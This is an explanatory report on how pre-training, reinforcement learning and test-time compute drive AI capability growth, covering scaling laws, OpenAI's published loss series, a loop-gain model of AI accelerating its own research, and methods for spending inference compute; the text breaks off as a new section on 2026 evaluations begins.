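# Test-time compute and pre-training as drivers of AI capability growth through 2030

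## The three uses of compute and the claim that they reinforce one another

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers make them more capable largely by using more computation, or compute, in three ways. Pre-training builds a model from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model further on tasks and strengthens the behavior that led to success. Test-time compute is what the finished model uses to work on a particular problem, which it can answer at once or after many pages of reasoning. According to the flywheel claim, gains from these three uses feed back into one another, so that AI development increasingly drives itself. If this is right, progress could continue or accelerate to 2030 with little further input from outside. Otherwise, it depends on how long investors, power companies and chip factories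 can keep supplying more money, electricity and chips.

### What the compute pays for

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and developers measure compute in FLOP.

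During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly and holds a great deal of knowledge, but has not been trained specifically to solve problems or follow instructions.

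Reinforcement learning provides some of that practice. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, such as a unit test for a computer program or a proof checker for a theorem, grades the rollouts, and the training program updates the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. When the check is automatic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of the compute goes to generating the rollouts, which means running the model (inference) during training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4.

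At test time the model's parameters are fixed, and extra compute goes into longer reasoning, more attempts, search or additional agents. Briski writes in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an article for Nvidia, that a hard query can easily take more than 100 times the compute of a single quick answer. Nvidia sells chips, so it has an interest in demand for compute.

Under two standard approximations, a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token for inference and 6N for training. Inference takes 2N because the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about another 4N FLOP per token. A pre-training run on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

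Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (N) on 10 trillion tokens of text (D) takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and generating one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10¹⁶. The developer would have to serve 60 billion short answers, but only 600 million long ones, before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. In general, the two are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on (6ND ÷ 2N = 3D). These approximations leave out the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another across very long texts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

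The formulas also show why the two kinds of spending suit different purposes. A developer pays for a training run once and the improvement reaches every later use of the model, but a larger N makes each use more expensive, even for easy questions. Test-time compute adds to the cost of each use, but the user can choose where to spend it. Ord points out that a user might spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question.

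### How researchers measure progress

The usual measure of a base model is log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss or cross-entropy loss, and lower values are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all the predicted tokens. As an invented example, if a model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05, the losses would be 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average would be about 2.07. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, here about 8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens.

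Log-perplexity measures only the effect of pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. It also does not measure the effect of longer thinking at test time. Scores are difficult to compare between companies because they depend on how text is split into tokens.

Two other metrics measure what finished systems can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using the scores of models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones.

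The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a human expert ten hours. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that the model can work alone for that long.

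### From larger models to longer thinking, and back to larger models

Until 2023, AI developers relied mostly on larger pre-training runs. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the high point of that approach. It led the ECI for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for as long. By late 2024, the press was reporting that models substantially larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest practical gains, possibly because good training text was running short.

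On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. One chart in the announcement showed o1's performance on a difficult mathematics test rising with more reinforcement learning, and another showed it rising with more compute used to answer each problem. Other developers soon followed, and capabilities began to improve faster. Epoch AI notes that it is hard to say which change caused the faster improvement, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

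The 2026 models overturned the view, still reasonable when Ord expressed it in October 2025, that the era of rapidly scaling pre-training was coming to a close. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). From these figures, the AI commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) estimates that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

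By late 2026 all three uses of compute were producing gains at once. Raschka describes a division of labour in which pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets the model apply it. That is a reason to expect the uses to strengthen one another, but only in one direction, from the base model to the finished system. For a flywheel, the finished system must also help improve base models.

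### Three return paths

One way test-time compute can improve training is by producing better data. A model that reasons for a long time can produce better work than it could by answering immediately, and a developer can train the next model on that work. Ord sketches how this might go in mathematics and programming: have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, test them, and add the best to the next base model's training data. Alternatively, the developer can train the existing model to give the improved answers without the long reasoning, which is a form of distillation. The improved model can then reason at length again, from a higher starting point.

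Research is another use of compute. AI systems write code, run experiments and propose ideas for the laboratories that build them, and better systems should do more of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". This research often produces methods that get the same result from less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by these efficiency gains, so a laboratory can advance without buying more chips.

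Buying chips is the remaining path. More capable models attract more paying customers, and the revenue pays for more compute, which can go into training or into running more copies of the model. Test-time compute raises the quality of what a company can sell, but Ord warns that each tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of using a system by up to tenfold, which would reduce the profit available for buying chips.

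People use "flywheel" loosely, sometimes for only the data path, sometimes for the ordinary business cycle of sales and reinvestment, and sometimes for little more than a rising curve. "Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" overlap with it but usually refer to AI systems improving AI. Here, "flywheel" means a cycle in which a gain in capability produces data, research or money that brings about the next gain. Such a cycle can exist and still be weak, so it matters how much each gain adds to the next.

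### Loop gain

Call the amount that comes back the loop gain, g: the further gain that one unit of capability gain produces after one turn of the cycle. Start with a gain of 1. The first turn adds g, the next adds g × g, and so on, for a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, each turn adds less than the one before, and the total approaches 1/(1 − g) times the initial gain. With g = 0.5, the total levels off at twice the initial gain. If g is 1, every turn adds as much as the last, and if g is above 1, each turn adds more than the last.

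| Loop gain g | Total after 5 turns | Total after 20 turns | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 21.0 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | 225.0 | no limit |

After five turns, a cycle that will eventually die out (g = 0.9) looks similar to one that will not (g = 1). A short record of fast progress is therefore poor evidence about whether the cycle in AI development will die out.

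The gains from the return paths roughly add. If data returned 0.4, research 0.3 and revenue 0.2, the combined loop gain would be 0.9, although none of the paths comes near 1 alone. Within each path the links multiply, so one weak link can hold back the whole path. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the research path into three links: higher capability yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort yields higher capability. Davidson's doubt is about the second link, because researchers also need compute for their experiments and extra labour may have to wait for it.

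Growth can also continue with a loop gain well below 1 if there are steady contributions from outside the cycle. Suppose g is 0.5 and investors and new staff add 1 unit of progress every turn. Progress settles at 2 units per turn for as long as the contributions last. On a chart this looks like a self-sustaining process, but once the contributions stop, progress per turn halves with each turn. Much of the history of AI fits this pattern. Cotra argues that before AI systems contributed much to research, steady growth in hiring and compute offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

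One can therefore test whether the three uses of compute reinforce one another by asking what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing. Davidson applies this test to the research path by asking whether progress would accelerate with compute held fixed. Outside inputs are harder to identify on the revenue path, since past gains are part of why investors put money in. The stricter reading counts only chips that customers' payments cover as reinforcement and treats the rest as outside inputs.

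The 2026 jump in pre-training shows how much the distinction matters. It could be a sign that AI systems are speeding up research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer gw, instead attributes the jump to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pre-training, then applying two years of mostly human research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the jump was a stored-up push and would be weak evidence about g.

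All of this is an illustration, not a forecasting model. The figures for g above are invented, and g depends on the unit used to measure capability. It also leaves out time, though a round of reinforcement learning is much quicker than building a data centre. And g does not stay constant, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows. It improved by playing with the help of search, training on the results and playing again. Ord recounts that within three days it was beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none, and that after 40 days it reached a plateau.

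A loop gain below 1 can still have large effects. At 0.9, the cycle multiplies the effect of any outside change by ten. Davidson thinks the evidence on whether automated research would keep accelerating could "go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

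## Pre-training: what larger runs buy

Researchers can forecast fairly well how far a larger pre-training run will lower a base model's loss, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's loss figures, published in late 2026, suggest that pre-training had worked for the large model GPT-4.5 and that other methods were cheaper at the time. The model's reception in 2025 had led many people to conclude that pre-training had stopped working.

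### The 2022 scaling law

The best-known forecasting formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then looked for one equation that would fit the final loss L of them all. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they settled on

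L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by training it on limited text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Since a run takes about 6ND FLOP, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger network and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger networks, recommending 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this recommendation partly to the training schedule. Training adjusts the parameters in large steps early in a run and in small steps towards its planned end, and the 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model. A model measured partway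 through was still being adjusted in large steps, so its loss was higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found it was best to double the text whenever the network doubled in size.

DeepMind tested this against its own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, Gopher's penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. Gopher was short of text, and Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower by a little under 0.06. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. A small change in average loss can hide a large one on the few tokens that require knowledge or thought,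 because most tokens in a text are easy to predict.

We can use the same constants to estimate the gain from a much larger run. The table below starts from Chinchilla and multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten at each row, which multiplies compute by 100.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
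| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the gap between the loss and its floor. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.12, and the second, which takes 100 times as much compute, lowers it by only 0.06. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on what the lower loss lets the model do, which the formula does not predict.

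### Corrections to the constants

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI noticed that the constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20 and its other two methods of analysis supported that ratio. They recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper, using each dot's position to find a run's size and compute, and its colour to find the loss. From 240 runs they obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

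DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The early stop also explains the original narrow error bars, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required some 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, changing the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

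With the unrounded Epoch AI constants, increasing compute to 100 times Chinchilla's cuts the loss above the floor from 0.16 to 0.07. This reduction of 0.09 compares with 0.12 under the original constants. The Epoch AI constants also give a higher floor and put Chinchilla closer to it.

Work on the same data continues. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates a loss floor of 1.76 and a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter. It finds that the loss above the floor falls with the sixth root of compute, so 100 times the compute divides it by about 2.2. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines DeepMind's most widely copied method, in which researchers fix the compute, train models of several sizes and fit a parabola to find the best size. Because the parabola is an approximation, it can bias the result when loss responds unequally to model size and the amount of training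 text. The recommendation to grow parameters and tokens at about the same rate has held up well under these corrections, but estimates of the floor and the best ratio still differ.

These numbers all come from DeepMind's text and the training methods of 2022. The law finds the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers now also consider the cost of using the model afterwards, which the law ignores. A company that will run its model billions of times, for customers and in reinforcement learning, does better to train a smaller network on more text than the law recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this "overtraining" at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio for leading models.

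### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to that date, on 27 February 2025. It was a clear improvement on the company's previous general model. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it at 137 on the ECI, against 130 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning, released three days before GPT-4.5. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o1 do not overlap.

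Customers could therefore get better results from a model that reasoned before answering than from a larger one that did not. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written later in 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Anthropic model. That was a serious failing for a company that sells coding tools, but losing to a competitor's model is little evidence of whether the larger run had lowered the loss as expected.

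GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier numbered GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI did not have enough spare chips. You estimates that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run the experiments that teach it how to train the next model. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible and would require capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year.

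For a while, using reinforcement learning to train an existing base model to reason also gave gains comparable to those from a much larger pre-training run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Transformer adds that OpenAI was under market pressure to release something better by the summer, and that a larger base model could not have been ready by then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) accordingly emphasised built-in reasoning and efficiency. GPT-5 outperformed o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, while generating 50–80% fewer tokens, and replaced both o3 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. It scored 150 on the ECI.

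Elon Musk's company xAI took the more expensive route and pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but the result was not markedly better than GPT-5. Some observers told the publication Transformer that xAI had lacked the better training methods rivals were developing. Larger runs were therefore competing for chips with experiments that make every later run more productive, and in 2025 the experiments were often the better use of those chips. Josh You did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP run before 2027.

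### OpenAI's loss series

The figures OpenAI published in November 2026 make it possible to look at pre-training on its own. Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A model that predicts text is also a compressor, because a token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. Text therefore takes fewer bits to store when the model predicts it better.

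OpenAI tested 13 of its base models on the same set of code from its own codebase, held out of their training. The table combines the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with one for an unreleased model from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The last two columns convert each value into perplexity and into the probability the model typically gave the correct token (the geometric mean).

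| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

These losses are far below the 1.94 in the Chinchilla example mainly because code is more repetitive than ordinary text, so the two sets of losses can't be compared directly.

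The typical probability rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, a system that makes discoveries. That is the main reason to take the remaining few hundredths seriously. It is also a reason for caution, because nothing in the mathematics makes 0.68 or 0.70 a threshold, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Those capabilities also don't come from the base model alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

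GPT-4.5 looks much better in this series than it did to customers. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, and that GPT-4.5 matches GPT-5.5, from 2026. The larger run had produced a base model about a year ahead of OpenAI's later ones. OpenAI then went back to weaker base models and improved what it built on top of them.

Raschka reads the chart as proof that pre-training has not reached a plateau. He would like to see it plotted against training compute, but OpenAI gives only dates. The chart shows that base models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from larger runs rather than better methods or data, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2022 law.

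### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the series. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, even with the unreleased model left out. At the new rate, it falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

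The factor of seven depends heavily on the years before the break, when progress was uneven. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year. Then, apart from GPT-4.5, it hardly moved until the end of 2025. The rate of 0.022 averages that drop with the long flat stretch that followed. The pace in 2026 is about twice that of the drop alone. Some of the fall in 2026 also only took OpenAI back to the loss GPT-4.5 had reached.

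This fits the backlog explanation from gw, who calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks the METR analysis should have included it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems with Spud and then train something larger with its spare computing capacity. The argument relies partly on guesses about which model is which, and gw does not present it as certain.

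Faster research is the more consequential possibility. If AI systems were already finding better ways to pre-train their successors, the steep line would be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development. But according to Lorica, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. This is some evidence that the fall in 2026 mostly had another cause, though AI systems may still have helped with the ordinary work of preparing those runs.

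If a backlog explains the steep line, the line should flatten once the backlog is used up, whereas faster research should keep it steep. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, progress at the steep rate would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in February or March 2027, while progress at the old rate would reach it between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The next few base models should therefore be much more informative than any further analysis of the existing 13.

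Another concern, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the series may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 900 but the average rises to about 0.95. That increase equals more than two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change in 2024 would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were and exaggerate the flat stretch. It could not produce a fall two years later, which would take a second change in the opposite direction.

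Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The test set consists of code, and companies have been training newer models on more code, so the loss on it could fall quickly without a matching improvement elsewhere. OpenAI also concedes that the set is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the worry about code on the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data, correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This makes code in general less of a worry, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or use its code, and a small sample of that code could still have peculiarities that suit some models better than others.

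The models with the lowest losses are also the ones that began to produce new mathematics, so if the fall in loss were an artefact, it would have to coincide with real advances. Raschka finds it fascinating how closely loss still follows perceived performance. The fall is therefore probably real, though its exact steepness is doubtful. Of the possible causes, a backlog released together with larger runs best fits both the timing and the earlier position of GPT-4.5.

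Anthropic's figures offer a partial check. The company's own loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, also falls over time. A lower curve for one company would not show that it had the better base model, because each company measures loss on its own text, and easier text gives a lower loss. Each also uses its own tokenizer, which can shift the result, as in the example above. Mowshowitz, who had urged Anthropic to publish before it did, argues that the trend within one family of models matters most at first. Ranking the companies would require testing all the models on the same new text and dividing the total loss by a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters.

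### Data, methods and scale

Since neither company relates its losses to compute, experiments on small public models are the clearest evidence of where efficiency gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text runs from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Patel and Han then trained models on old recipes with new text, and the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

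Patel and Han compared models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than on loss, because a model trained on one collection has an advantage in predicting similar text. They repeated runs to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved performance as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they give a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly 1.9 a year.

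At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a network of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Chinchilla itself took almost 60,000 times as much compute, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100 million times as much. The experiment is convincing at small scale because it varies text and recipe separately while holding compute fixed, which no leading company has done in public. The relative contributions of text and recipe may be quite different in a large model, for reasons Patel and Han discuss.

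A small network has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large network can learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and may do better with more of both. Strict filtering can even harm it, because the developer then has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger and more varied collection. The experiment therefore probably overstates the value of better text for the largest models. It almost certainly understates the value of better recipes, many of which exist to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips or reducing the memory that long texts require. Such a method saves little or no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where these problems don't arise, but a run at 10²⁶ FLOP might fail without it.

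If data remains the main source of gains, pre-training becomes more vulnerable to a shortage of good text, unless model-written text can fill the gap, which Patel and Han did not test.

Their yearly rate does allow a rough check on whether a backlog could explain OpenAI's fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Suppose that the loss above the floor shrinks with the sixth root of effective compute, as in the 2026 refit of the Chinchilla data. The result depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which is unknown. With a floor of 0.3 the fall requires about 5 times the effective compute, with 0.5 about 15 times, and with 0.6 about 50 times. Two years of research at 1.9 times a year multiply effective compute by 3.5, so the training runs would have to be 1.5 to 15 times as large. The lower half of that range is easy to believe, because OpenAI had cut back its pre-training in 2025 while its stock of chips was growing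 quickly. At the upper end, either OpenAI made an exceptionally large jump in scale or its research had become faster.

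## Test-time compute: what longer thinking buys

A model's gains from test-time compute depend largely on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and on how long the model can make progress before it starts to repeat itself. The best models of 2026 can make use of far more test-time compute than those of 2024, but each further gain still tends to require several times as much compute as the one before.

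### Ways to spend more on a problem

The simplest method is a longer chain of thought. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little computation if it has to answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, they become part of the text it reads, and later steps can build on or correct them. The drawback is that the model writes tokens one at a time, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to write.

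A user can also run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. This method raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3% (Stanford course slides, 2026). The gains stopped before 100 samples.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, because adding votes makes the most common answer more likely to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and its other answers are scattered. A vote among 100 attempts is then right almost 90% of the time. If the two figures are swapped, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is practically never right.

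With a reliable verifier, one right answer among many is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so pass@50 is about 92%. This is only the chance that at least one of the 50 answers is right. Without a verifier to identify the right ones, the user has 50 answers, of which two or three are right on average.

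The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model share its weaknesses. Suppose the 5% is an average over many problems, and the model solves half of them 10% of the time and the other half never. Fifty attempts then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the rest, for a total of about 50% instead of the formula's 92%. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, which scored almost 0% with one attempt and over 15% with 1,000, but needed a million to score over 30%.

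An imperfect verifier limits the method further. If a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time, about half of the answers that pass are right. On a harder problem, where the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 2% of the passing answers are right, and running more attempts does not improve that share. Harder problems therefore need more accurate verifiers. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising as they increased the number of samples ten-thousandfold. When they had to pick an answer by voting or with a model trained to score answers, improvement stopped after several hundred samples.

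Search methods try to save compute by judging attempts before they are finished, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest. This worked very well in Go, where AlphaGo Zero could estimate who was winning from any position, but a half-finished proof is harder to judge. Beam search, a common version for text, keeps the N partial answers that the model itself considers most probable. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that accuracy stayed level or fell as N grew, and that for two of the models tested it fell sharply once N exceeded 2, which suggests that probable wording is a poor guide to correct reasoning. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argues that if search were enough, chess would have been solved in the 1960s, and that even good search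 gives a quick boost and then levels off because it has to look at the right possibilities, which takes a better model.

A model can also compute more before it writes each token. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, pass each token through a stack of blocks, and a looped transformer passes it through the same blocks again. Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 blocks twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate blocks, but the model stores only half as many block parameters. Its developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) cites a 3.5-billion-parameter model that improves on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops.

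Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka thinks this is likely, but quotes OpenAI's chief scientist saying that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping can at most have doubled the sequential computation per token, and Astra still does its long thinking mainly in written text.

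Finally, a team of agents can share a job. One agent divides the work, other copies of the model each do a part with their own working memory, and the first agent combines the results. The time saved depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a fifth of it does, 100 agents finish the job at most 4.8 times as fast as one.

### The logarithmic curve

In OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of test-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread this kind of chart. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten, so a straight line means equal gains at rapidly rising cost. Suppose $1 of compute gives 40% accuracy and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. Going from 40% to 50% then costs an extra $9, and going from 60% to 70% costs an extra $900. OpenAI's next model,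 o3, cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Part of the curve's shape comes from the mix of tasks in a benchmark. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the tokens that agents needed for cybersecurity and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that would take a person longer took agents more tokens, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so each increase in the token budget let agents complete another group of tasks.

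Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes spending more on a larger task from spending more to do better on the same task. A person charges 40 times as much for a week's work as for an hour's, so if a model's costs grow at the same rate, its price advantage is unchanged. That advantage shrinks only where the model's costs grow faster than the person's.

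How often that happens is unclear. AISI fitted a power law relating token use to human task time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which is close to proportional at the upper end. But it also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to a 40-hour week, human time grows 2,400-fold, while those token counts grow about a million-fold. Estimates of the cost of having an AI system do a week's work are therefore very rough.

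### What models gained in 2026

The most useful recent curves come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI-led study. It tested six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same software and token budgets. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. When an attempt exceeded the model's context window, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary the model had written.

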